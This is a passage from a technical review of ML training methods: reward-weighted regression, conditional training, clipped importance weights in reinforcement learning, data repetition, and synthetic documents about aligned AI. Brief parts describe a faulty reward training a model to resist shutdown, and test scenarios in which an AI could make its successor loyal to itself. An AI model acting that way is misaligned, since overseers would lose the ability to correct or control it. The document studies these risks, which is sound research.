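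The weights for personal information were even closer to equal. A sentence of 50 characters with one phone number has a reward of −0.02. With a β of 10, its weight is 0.998, compared with 1 for a harmless sentence. With AWR's β of 0.1, the gap is larger, but the harmless sentence still has only about 1.2 times the weight.

More likely, the weights were too weak to have much effect. For toxicity, RWR could divide the odds of a fully toxic sentence by at most 2.7. If every sentence were either entirely toxic or harmless, an ideal model's score would fall from 0.0141 to about 0.005, still nearly five times the score of conditional training. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored samples that could contain several sentences and drew them with settings that favour likely words. Even so, RWR with a β of 1 could hardly have matched conditional training.

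Stronger weights would not necessarily have been unstable. In the same simplified case, reaching 0.0011 takes a weight of 1/13 on toxic sentences, or a β of about 0.39. Because toxic sentences are so rare, the effective sample size would still be about 99% of the actual one. Lowering the weight of a rare kind of text barely reduces the effective sample size, though raising it can reduce the effective sample size enormously.

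The experiment doesn't show how stronger weights would have performed. The researchers chose β based on both the scores and the distance from GPT-3, so any smaller values they tried must have done worse on that combination. This may be because training was unstable, or because stronger weights move a model away from GPT-3 even when training goes perfectly.

Much of RWR's loss of ability may have come from its large batch size. In the toxicity runs, RWR and AWR processed 1,024 sequences at each training step, while the other methods processed 64, so they took a sixteenth as many steps over the same number of tokens. Their GLUE scores were 58.2 and 66.0, against 72.1 for ordinary training. In the runs on personal information, where they also used 64 sequences per step, they scored 70.1 and 72.7. The task and both methods' values of β changed too, so this isn't a clean test, but the scores fit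 undertraining better than an effect of the weights.

Mild weights also did badly in a larger model. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 prompts and responses. They rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and used a β of 5, so s was 0.2. If the rewards were roughly normal, the effective share was about 96%. GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 to 10.

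| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | 7.06 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 7.02 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 6.05 |
| RWR | 5.62 |

RWR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which is odd because weights this even should have little effect. The most likely reason is that the models trained on different data. The model with ordinary fine-tuning learned from selected demonstrations, while the RWR model then trained further on a mixture that also drew on pairs of better and worse responses. At s = 0.2, a response one standard deviation below average keeps 82% of the weight of an average one, so RWR would have taught the model many of the worse responses too.

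### Why a label can replace a weight

Conditional training is closely related to weighting. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model that has seen the "good" label gives a continuation y of context x the probability

m(y|x, good) = p(y|x) × P(good|x,y) / P(good|x).

This is the tilting formula again, with the probability that y is good as the weight. Good sentences have a weight of 1 and bad ones a weight of 0, so the label tilts the distribution much more strongly than RWR did, and exactly as much as a filter that removes every bad sentence. But every sentence still counts equally in the loss, so the model can also learn grammar and facts from the bad ones.

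But the label, like a large weight, doesn't add good examples to the data. If only one in 100 continuations of the shutdown scenario is aligned, the model must learn what to write after the "good" label in that scenario mostly from that one continuation and whatever generalizes from good text elsewhere. This hardly mattered in the toxicity experiment, because harmless sentences were plentiful.

Labels can also take a model beyond its data. Hu and colleagues put the reward itself in the prompt and asked for answers with a reward of 5, though most rewards in their experiment were between −2.5 and 2.5. No weighting of the existing answers could have an average reward above that of the best one, so the model had to extrapolate. The good ratings suggest that it succeeded, but the judges looked at helpfulness, and the human judges did not check whether the answers were true.

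### Larger models with labels

Korbak and colleagues used models that were tiny even for 2023. GPT-3, which they used as a yardstick, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many. Their training data were also small. Some open models with just 3 billion parameters have since trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times as much. The methods could rank differently at that scale, and no comparison as complete as theirs has tested whether they do. They did note that Google's PaLM 2, a commercial model, had achieved good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

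In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on data in which they had inserted a tag into harmful passages. When generating text, they steered the model away from continuations in which it was likely to produce that tag. Together with other changes to the data, including rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard tests of ability did not fall, although the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The reduction in successful attacks reflects all these changes combined, so it doesn't show how much the tags contributed.

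It is also unclear how a model pretrained with labels behaves when they are missing in use, according to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). Chatbot users don't type a "good" token, so a developer has to add it behind the scenes or rely on the training to carry over to unlabelled prompts.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the two labels with 844 features that describe the content of the next stretch of text. They obtained the features from another model's internal activity, so they didn't have to decide in advance which properties to control. The features enter their 3-billion-parameter model through a separate channel, so the text can't change them. In an ordinary model, a few lines of hostile text can make the model predict more hostile text, which can weaken the effect of a label in the same stream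 of tokens.

To test this, they steered models toward a chosen concept and let an attacker try to remove the concept by adding text to the prompt. Under one automated attack, their model kept about 90% of the concept's strength, while two other 3-billion-parameter models that received the instruction in the prompt kept 26% and 19%. Those two models were far more capable in general. Attacks that wrote directly into the new model's internals weakened its steering about as much as they weakened other methods.

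Labelling also took a lot of compute. Castillo and colleagues labelled 54 billion tokens and repeated them almost ten times to reach 500 billion, and they blame this repetition for slightly lower scores on tests of ability. Labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining. A classifier that only sorts text into good and bad needs much less, but the developer has to settle on one definition of "good" before training begins.

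## Clipped weights in reinforcement learning of language models

Korbak and colleagues weighted existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training data. It produces several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Training also weights the answers because the copy of the model that wrote them usually differs slightly from the copy being trained.

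### Why the answers need weights

A common method compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. The advantage A is the answer's reward minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Training moves the parameters in the direction of

A × gradient of log p(answer),

averaged over the answers. This is the right direction for raising the model's average reward only if the answers come from the model as it is now.

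Three common practices break that condition. Developers take several training steps on each batch of answers, so every step after the first uses answers from an older version of the model. Many also keep sampling while training continues, because long answers would otherwise leave the hardware idle. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested training with answers up to 128 steps old. Finally, sampling and training usually run on different software. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, even with identical parameters, the sampling program could give a token a probability of 1 while the training program gave it 0.

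Let q be the probability that the sampling copy gave a token and p the probability that the current model gives it. The token's ratio is

r = p / q,

and the weight of an answer with T tokens is the product of its ratios,

w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T.

This is the importance weight from the first section, with the current model as the target distribution. Multiplying each answer's update by w makes the average correct again. Developers can compute both probabilities, so unlike the Daybreak pollsters, they know the selection probabilities, provided the sampling software reports the ones it actually used.

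### How the product explodes

Suppose the tokens are independent and each token's log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.05, so that the two copies typically differ by about 5% on a token's probability. The log-weight of a T-token answer then has a standard deviation s of 0.05 × √T, and the exp(−s²) formula for normally distributed log-weights gives the effective share of the data. The last two columns show the effect of capping the answer weights at 8.

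| Answer length in tokens | s | Median weight | Effective share | Effective share with cap | Total weight left after cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.29 | 8% | 24% | 84% |
| 4,000 | 3.16 | 0.007 | 0.005% | 6% | 28% |

Without the cap, a single answer would carry about a third of the total weight in a typical batch of 512 answers with 4,000 tokens each. The cap prevents this but removes 72% of the weight. Li and Liu likewise find that untrimmed answer weights are unbiased, but their variance grows exponentially with answer length.

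Huang and colleagues saw this happen while training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with answers ten steps old. They capped the answer weights at 8, which had delayed collapse longer than any other method they tried for limiting or dropping large weights. The effective sample size still fell, then collapsed, and the model's accuracy dropped abruptly. Their remedy multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective share to its value with fresh answers, so the learning rate halves when the share falls to a quarter of that value. In a task with answers two steps old, the remedy combined with a reward baseline that accounts for the weights matched the accuracy of training on fresh answers in 42 hours instead of 105.

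Real token ratios have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes a test in which the effective share of the token ratios fell below one half at step 11, three steps sooner than predicted by assuming a normal distribution. Weighted training began to diverge from training on fresh answers at the same step.

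### Limits on single tokens

Most methods avoid the product by weighting each token's update by that token's ratio alone. In the example above, the effective share is then 99.8% at any answer length. But a token's ratio corrects only for the choice of that token given the text before it, not for how likely the current model is to write that text. According to *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation for a training library, the resulting bias can grow with the square of the answer's length.

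Proximal policy optimization (PPO) dates from 2017 and was first tested on simulated robots and video games. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" moves r to the nearest end of the range and ε is usually 0.2. When A is positive, the objective stops rising once r reaches 1.2, so the token's gradient becomes zero. When A is negative, the same happens below 0.8. PPO therefore drops the token for the rest of that batch, which is harsher than survey trimming. It also leaves one side open. If A is negative and r is large, the weight has no upper limit, so some software adds a second cut-off at 3.

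PPO is biased because it leaves out some updates. Scores on the seven robot tasks were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with its limit ε at 0.2, 0.76 with a tighter limit of 0.1, 0.70 with a looser limit of 0.3, and −0.39 with no limit. One task caused the negative average.

PPO's upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach a ratio of 1.2, while one at 1% reaches it when its probability rises to 1.2%. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report from the AI company MiniMax, describes how this affected words such as "However" and "Wait" in a model learning to reason. These words often begin a change of direction, and they were rare in the original model. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, but these words passed the limit after the first update and contributed nothing to the later ones.

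MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, keeps every token and caps only the weight:

min(r, 1 + ε) × A × gradient of log p(token).

CISPO, MiniMax's method, caps the weights, which survey statisticians call trimming. MiniMax acknowledged that the cap introduces a slight bias. In its test on a mathematics competition, CISPO matched DAPO, a variant of PPO with a higher upper limit, in half as many training steps. The company kept CISPO for the models described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison in which CISPO reached the best eventual performance among recent methods.

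Truncated importance sampling (TIS), which Yao and colleagues proposed for differences between software, applies the same kind of cap to another ratio:

min(p_training / p_sampling, C).

Both probabilities come from the same parameters. The cap C is often 2, and the bias comes from cutting off any part of the ratio above it. The developers of at least five training libraries added or tested truncated importance sampling (TIS) within three weeks of its publication. The later paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that TIS stabilised training even when the sampling copy stored its numbers at much lower precision.

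Differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can matter even when the current model generated every answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model that collapsed, including runs that took only one step per batch. If the log of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.05, a cap of 2 lies 14 standard deviations out and would practically never apply. The cap matters because the two programs occasionally give a token very different probabilities. These extreme differences are worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that in one such model, tokens with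 ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of the ratios.

### An average ratio for the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, objected to token ratios altogether. An importance weight works by averaging over many draws, they argued, but training sees only one draw at each position in an answer. Since the reward also applies to the whole answer, their method, GSPO, uses one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

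s_answer = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T).

It then applies PPO's formula to whole answers, with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004.

Taking the T-th root is an extreme case of flattening weights with a power between 0 and 1. For example, a 1,000-token answer with a true weight of 100 gets a ratio of 1.005. The answers that stay within the limits therefore have practically equal weights, and GSPO works mostly as a filter on whole answers. This introduces bias, because it removes nearly all of the correction that the true weights would make. *HISPO* (2026) also objects that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit and can't distinguish its parts.

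The root does solve a problem with length. Li gives the example of tokens with an average ratio of 1.1, whose product is 2.6 for a 10-token answer and about 13,780 for a 100-token answer. A fixed limit would drop the long answer and keep the short one, so the model would learn mostly from short answers. The example is somewhat artificial, because ratios must average 1 over the sampling copy's own choices. Most long answers instead get tiny weights (see the median column in the table), but they still lose their influence.

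Zheng and colleagues reported that training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with GSPO was stable throughout. GRPO, the token-level method they compared it with, converged normally only when they recorded which sub-networks the old model had used and forced the new one to reuse them. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, but the model still learned faster with it. Alibaba, where the researchers work, used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

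### Comparisons from 2026

Yu and colleagues compared corrections for software differences under one training recipe. The corrections included IcePop, which drops tokens whose ratios fall outside a fixed range, and CIS, their own method. The researchers trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics, with three runs per method, and measured average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

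| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS caps each ratio at 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the cap is about 3.1 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.23 for one at 90%. The reasoning is that the same numerical disturbance changes the ratio of an uncertain token much more, so a fixed cap mostly affects uncertain tokens. Many of the differences in the table are no larger than the variation between runs, but the accuracy losses in the failed runs were much larger. A fixed cap of 1.13 cut the first model's accuracy to 8.9% even though it affected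 about as many tokens as CIS did, so which weights a developer clips appears to matter more than how many. Raising the smallest weights as well as capping the largest reduced accuracy to 6.0%.

Variance explains only part of these collapses. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a task in which every answer earns the same reward. The average update is zero if the answers come from the current model. If they come from a sampling copy that differs from the model, the average update pulls the model toward that copy. The copy then receives the model's new parameters and distorts them again, so the error accumulates. Exact ratios cancel this drift, but capped ratios cancel only part of it. Marek and Ryabinin's correction, score centering, subtracts the drift directly and needs no weights.

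Li and colleagues tested these corrections by training a small model on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps. One copy used for sampling stored its numbers in 8 bits, and another kept the original parameters throughout. Accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% after training on fresh answers.

| Correction | Low-precision copy | Out-of-date copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% |
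| Token ratio with a cap of 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped ratio and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

With the low-precision copy, removing the drift was enough. With the out-of-date copy, weights also helped, because the gap kept growing as the model learned, but no correction worked nearly as well as using fresh answers. The result for PPO contradicts Marek and Ryabinin, who found that it still worked with out-of-date answers. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to which model each team compared the current one with. Their PPO runs used the model from just before each batch, so the limits did not reflect how far the model had already moved from the sampling copy.

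*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that dropping and capping extreme weights can itself cause collapse in long runs, and proposes adjusting the learning rate over time. Developers can also reduce the mismatch at its source. MiniMax computed its model's output layer at higher precision, which raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99. Rewards that had been stuck then began to rise. Li and colleagues give the sampling copy the latest parameters whenever the effective share falls below one half, which prevented collapses that capping alone did not.

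### The reward chooses the behaviour

In all these methods the weight multiplies A, and only A depends on whether an answer is good. Li describes the weight as "how much to trust this sample". If a faulty reward function favoured answers in which an AI system resists shutdown, perfect weights would train the model to resist more reliably. The collapses are therefore evidence about variance and drift, and they don't help a developer decide which values to favour.

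Clipping can still affect how quickly a rewarded behaviour spreads. Suppose a behaviour depends on one token with a probability of 1%, and each batch multiplies that probability by 1.2, PPO's limit. The behaviour then takes 22 batches to reach 50%, whether or not the developer wanted it.

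## Upweighting by repetition

The simplest way to give scarce text a large weight is to show it to the model many times. This avoids the oversized updates caused by multiplying the text's loss by a large factor, but with enough repetition the model memorizes it, which can make the model worse at other tasks.

### The harm from repeating a tenth of the data

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main runs, 90% of the tokens appeared once, and the other 10% came from a small random subset that was repeated many times. They varied the size of the subset, so one run might use 1% of the data ten times and another 0.01% of it 1,000 times.

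A few repeats or a great many did little harm, but in between, the harm was far out of proportion to the repeated data's 10% share of training. An 800-million-parameter model that saw 0.1% of the data 100 times was hardly better at predicting new text than an ordinary model with 340 million parameters. Leaving out the repeated tenth would have done much less harm.

Their explanation is that memorising the repeated text lowers the training loss even if it makes the model worse at everything else. The 800-million-parameter model normally has a loss of about 2.0 per token, a model half its size has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has zero. If memorising the repeated tenth uses up half of the model's capacity, the average training loss becomes

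0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is still below 2.0. When the subset is large and the repeats are few, the model can't memorise it. When the subset is tiny, memorising it takes little capacity. The harm is greatest when the model can just manage to memorise the subset. In the experiments, it peaked about where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. This supports the explanation, though the researchers did not measure capacity directly and call it a hypothesis.

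Survey theory does not predict this peak. Under Kish's formula, going from 100 passes over 0.1% of the data to 1,000 passes over 0.01% cuts the effective sample size from about 9 billion tokens to 1 billion. Yet at about 1,200 passes, a billion-parameter model had recovered to the level of an ordinary model 0.8 times its size. A model can memorise a small text and keep most of its capacity for the rest, whereas a heavily weighted record always counts at its full weight in a weighted average.

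Repetition most damaged models' ability to copy from earlier in the same text, which they need to pick up new names and patterns. When 3% of tokens were repeated at the most harmful rate, models performed like models a third their size on a copying test, but like models at most 15% smaller on ordinary text. Given the opening of *Harry Potter*, one very small model gave the correct ending of "Potters" a probability of less than 4% in the word's last three appearances, compared with more than 97% for the same model trained without repeated data.

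Hernandez and colleagues took a model pretrained with repeated text and fine-tuned it on Python code. It soon lost most of its advantage on the repeated text, but for several billion tokens it learned Python less well than a model pretrained on unique data. Developers who upweight text in pretraining also train the model further on other material, so the model could lose the memorised text and keep some of the damage from repetition. However, the experiment used extreme repetition and did not test whether values fade along with wording.

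### A few passes over all the data

A year later, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) reported a more encouraging result in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, repeating the whole dataset instead of a small part of it. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

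Later passes were worth less. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of passes after the first, their fitted formula gives the equivalent amount of new text as

U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)).

Training on a text for four passes is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes are worth 10.6 times as much. The total never exceeds 16.4 times, no matter how many passes are added.

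In the formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, and the researchers left out most of the runs in which it did harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) later found that the formula underpredicts loss at high repetition and that each extra pass does more damage than the one before. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that loss on a target domain started to rise after too many repeats.

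### How the two results fit together

Training on a whole dataset four times doesn't change any document's weight relative to the others. Hernandez and colleagues gave 0.1% of the data 100 times the weight of the rest, which is much closer to how a developer upweights a favoured text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a single quantity that predicts the cost of repeating a whole dataset:

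z = extra passes × parameters / different tokens.

The extra loss, compared with training on the same amount of new text, is about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte. For four passes at a typical ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, z is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.01. For the repeated subset in the worst case above, z is 99 × 800 million / 100 million, or about 790. Repeating only part of the data does less harm than this formula implies, but the gap between 0.6 and 790 is large enough to explain why the two papers seemed to disagree.

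Chai and Xiong also directly tested the effect of concentrating repeats on fewer texts. They held the model size, the number of unique tokens and the total number of repeats constant, and repeated either many texts once each or a third as many texts three times each. The concentrated version was worse by 0.004 bits per byte, a small difference in the expected direction. The timing of the copies mattered much more. Showing each block of data several times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46.

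Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the 2022 design with training budgets suited to each model's size. The harm again peaked at intermediate repetition. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens, which left the model no better than an ordinary run with two-thirds of the compute. For a 34-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 1,400 passes over 50,000 tokens. The worst subset was 90 times larger for a model ten times the size, so the most harmful amount of text isn't proportional to the number of parameters.

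### How many passes selected text can take

These experiments repeated ordinary text, while developers usually repeat text they consider especially good. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) suggests that the usual limits on repetition come from web text and may not apply to carefully selected material. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed repeated selected material with web text that appeared only once. The best number of passes was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. Selected text can therefore be repeated a few times, but nowhere near hundreds. When the researchers held a domain's share of the training data fixed, using more distinct text always gave a lower loss in that domain than repeating a smaller set more often.

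The best number of passes can rise or fall as models get larger, depending on how much text there is. It rose slightly when Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion tokens, the best number fell from 15 passes at 127 million parameters to about four at 2 billion. A developer with a fixed collection of special documents is in the second situation.

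Repeating data too many times can raise the loss and waste training. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), cutting the passes over a collection of mathematical text from 16 to 8 lowered the loss of a 520-million-parameter model by about 0.5 per token and halved the training budget. Four passes were worse than eight.

Li and colleagues found that models tolerated fewer repeats when the learning rate began to fall earlier, possibly because smaller steps let a model fit individual documents more closely. Developers often lower the learning rate in midtraining, the shorter stage on selected text after general pretraining, so they have reason to be cautious about repeating data there. Repetition can have different effects in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for teaching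 models to write long chains of reasoning, more passes over fewer examples could beat one pass over more examples at the same compute.

### A thousand passes over five million tokens

Suppose a developer wants 1% of a 500-billion-token run, or 5 billion tokens, to be text that shows excellent judgement, but has only 5 million tokens of it (5,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each). The developer could include each document 1,000 times or commission 5 billion tokens of new text on the same theme. The table shows the results of applying the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues to both plans and to some in between.

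| Different tokens | Passes needed to fill 5 billion tokens | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1,000 | 82 million |
| 50 million | 100 | 820 million |
| 313 million | 16 | 3.3 billion |
| 1.25 billion | 4 | 4.7 billion |
| 5 billion | 1 | 5 billion |

For the same training compute, new text is worth about 60 times as much as the 1,000 passes. Even 82 million is a high estimate, because the formula doesn't account for any harm from repetition.

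Most of the 1,000 passes would do almost nothing, because a text barely changes a model that can already predict it. A nominal weight of 1,000 therefore gives the documents far less than 1,000 times the influence of a single pass.

The damage to the rest of the model would probably be limited. At a loss of 2.0 per token, memorising 1% of the data lowers the average loss by 0.02, so memorisation reduces the overall loss only if it raises the loss on everything else by less than about 0.02. If the memorised share is 10%, that limit is 0.22. The number of passes may also be above the most harmful range. Extending the fit from Hernandez and colleagues to a model with 7 billion parameters puts most of the harm between about 13 and 610 passes, though this extrapolates from much smaller models. More likely, the model would be able to recite the 5,000 documents but would have learned little about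 good judgement in situations they don't cover. The claim about judgement is an inference from how the models predicted new text, since none of these experiments measured values.

A small trial could easily fail to reveal the problem. In a 5-billion-token trial with the same 1% share, the developer would need only ten passes over the documents. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns about this risk, because a trial and a full run can use identical proportions and still repeat a scarce dataset very different numbers of times.

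Five passes over the documents would come to 25 million tokens, or 0.005% of the full run. The developer could reach 1% without more passes by putting the same 25 million tokens in a midtraining stage of 2.5 billion tokens. This would not add any information to the documents.

### Interviewing more people

Survey researchers make the same choice when a sample has too few people from a rare group. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, two older members of an underrepresented group each had a weight of 30, so together they stood for 60 people. On a yes/no question that divides such people evenly, the average of two answers has a typical error of 35 percentage points, whatever weight it is given. Interviewing 58 more such people would reduce the error to 6.5 points.

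The regression model that Chudnovsky and colleagues use to explain their results has the same structure. Each example contains an error from unobserved factors, and all copies of an example share that error. If one error has variance σ², the total error has variance r²σ² for r copies but only rσ² for r new examples, whose errors partly cancel. Averaging leaves a typical error of σ for the copies and σ/√r for the new examples, which is about 32 times smaller when r is 1,000.

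A language model needs examples of many different situations, and 5,000 documents can cover few of them. A sample that size would be plenty for a poll, since it would estimate the share with some trait to within about 0.7 percentage points. New documents are valuable mainly because they can cover more situations, so 5 billion tokens about the same three dilemmas would lose much of that value.

### Rephrased copies

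Five billion tokens are nearly 4 billion words, far more than a team of people could write, so in practice a language model would write most of them. Developers who add synthetic documents about AI behaviour do this. It is cheaper to have a model rephrase the existing documents. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested rewriting web pages as cleaner prose or as questions and answers.

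Rephrasing helps, but it does not fully replace new text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that, across more than a thousand models, the best training mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, and rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) concludes that synthetic text can beat natural text, but only when developers design it carefully.

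Rephrased copies resemble interviews with several members of one household, whose answers tend to agree. If any two rewrites of a document have a correlation of ρ on some trait, the standard formula for such clusters says that m rewrites are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent documents. For 1,000 rewrites, that is 91 documents when ρ is 0.01, 10 when it is 0.1, and one when it is 1. Sentence structure may have a correlation near zero, because the rewriting changes it. A factual mistake or a moral blind spot in the original can have a correlation near 1, because a faithful rewrite preserves it.

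If 100 of the 5,000 documents contain a serious mistake, 1,000 faithful rewrites of each document produce 100,000 texts with a mistake, the same 2% as before. These flawed rewrites may do more harm than exact copies, since a model trained on many wordings of the same claim could learn the claim instead of memorising a sentence. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) rewards rewrites for staying true to their source, which guards against invented facts but also tends to preserve the source's errors.

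*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) finds pairs of related documents and trains a model to write one from the other, which produces texts that go beyond paraphrase. These texts should correlate less with any single document, but they all depend on the model that wrote them. If that model makes a mistake about a type of situation, the mistake can recur throughout the 5 billion tokens. A developer can reduce this risk by using several writing models and having people check a random sample of the texts, though models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes.

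## Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems

Developers who have too little text showing good AI behaviour can use language models to write more of it. Each new document counts once in training, so no single text needs an extreme weight or hundreds of repeats. Several teams tried this in 2026, and it worked well on tests that resembled the added documents but less consistently on others.

### Eighty written answers

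The idea of changing a model's values with purpose-written text is older. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on only 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down how the model should treat eight groups of sensitive topics. For example, it should treat beauty as subjective. A professional writer then answered each question in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and the other ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly.

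Human raters, who did not know which model wrote each answer, scored new answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the chosen positions. The fine-tuned models scored higher than both the original models and models fine-tuned on 100 neutral passages from books and Wikipedia. The effect grew with model size, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. On most tests of ability, the largest fine-tuned model scored within 1% of the original. But every question used in the ratings came from the targeted topics, and the fine-tuned models picked up some new stereotypes, such as linking Jewish people with intelligence.

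### Millions of documents about AI behaviour

Web text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI systems might deceive people. A model trained on such text might learn that AI systems behave badly, and then behave badly itself when a developer asks it to act as one. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested for it by pretraining models on different amounts of text about AI.

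Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. It trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the models would know the format of the test. The researchers compared four versions of the data:

- Unfiltered data, with whatever the web contains about AI.
- Filtered data, without the documents that a keyword blocklist flagged as being about AI or hostile machines. The blocklist caught 9.3% of the pretraining data. The researchers filled the gap by sampling again from the rest, which gave the remaining text an average weight of 1.1.
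- Unfiltered data plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about misaligned AI systems, roughly 1% of the total.
- Unfiltered data plus the same amount of synthetic text about aligned AI systems.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. In each one, an AI system has to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

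Language models wrote news stories, research papers, film summaries and other documents for the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, essays and podcasts. Each scenario got about 2,800 documents in which an AI system in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The researchers held out the other 1,503 scenarios, which came from a textbook, and had no documents written for them. The table gives the misalignment rates before post-training.

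| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus aligned documents | 4% | 4% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing text about AI, and doing both was only slightly better than adding alone. The researchers point out that in many of the aligned documents the AI system considers the misaligned action and then rejects it. A model trained on filtered data has hardly any examples of AI systems in such situations to learn from.

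The 45% misalignment rate for unfiltered data is weaker evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment than it looks. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The unfiltered model also had the strongest bias toward one answer position. It may therefore have chosen some misaligned answers regardless of their content, and some of the improvement from filtering may come from fewer such answers.

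The researchers also tried fiction in midtraining, including 881 million tokens of public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI system, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misalignment far less than the scenario documents did. The researchers suggest this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery. They also concede that the scenario documents may have done better mainly because those documents resembled the test.

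### Late documents and post-training

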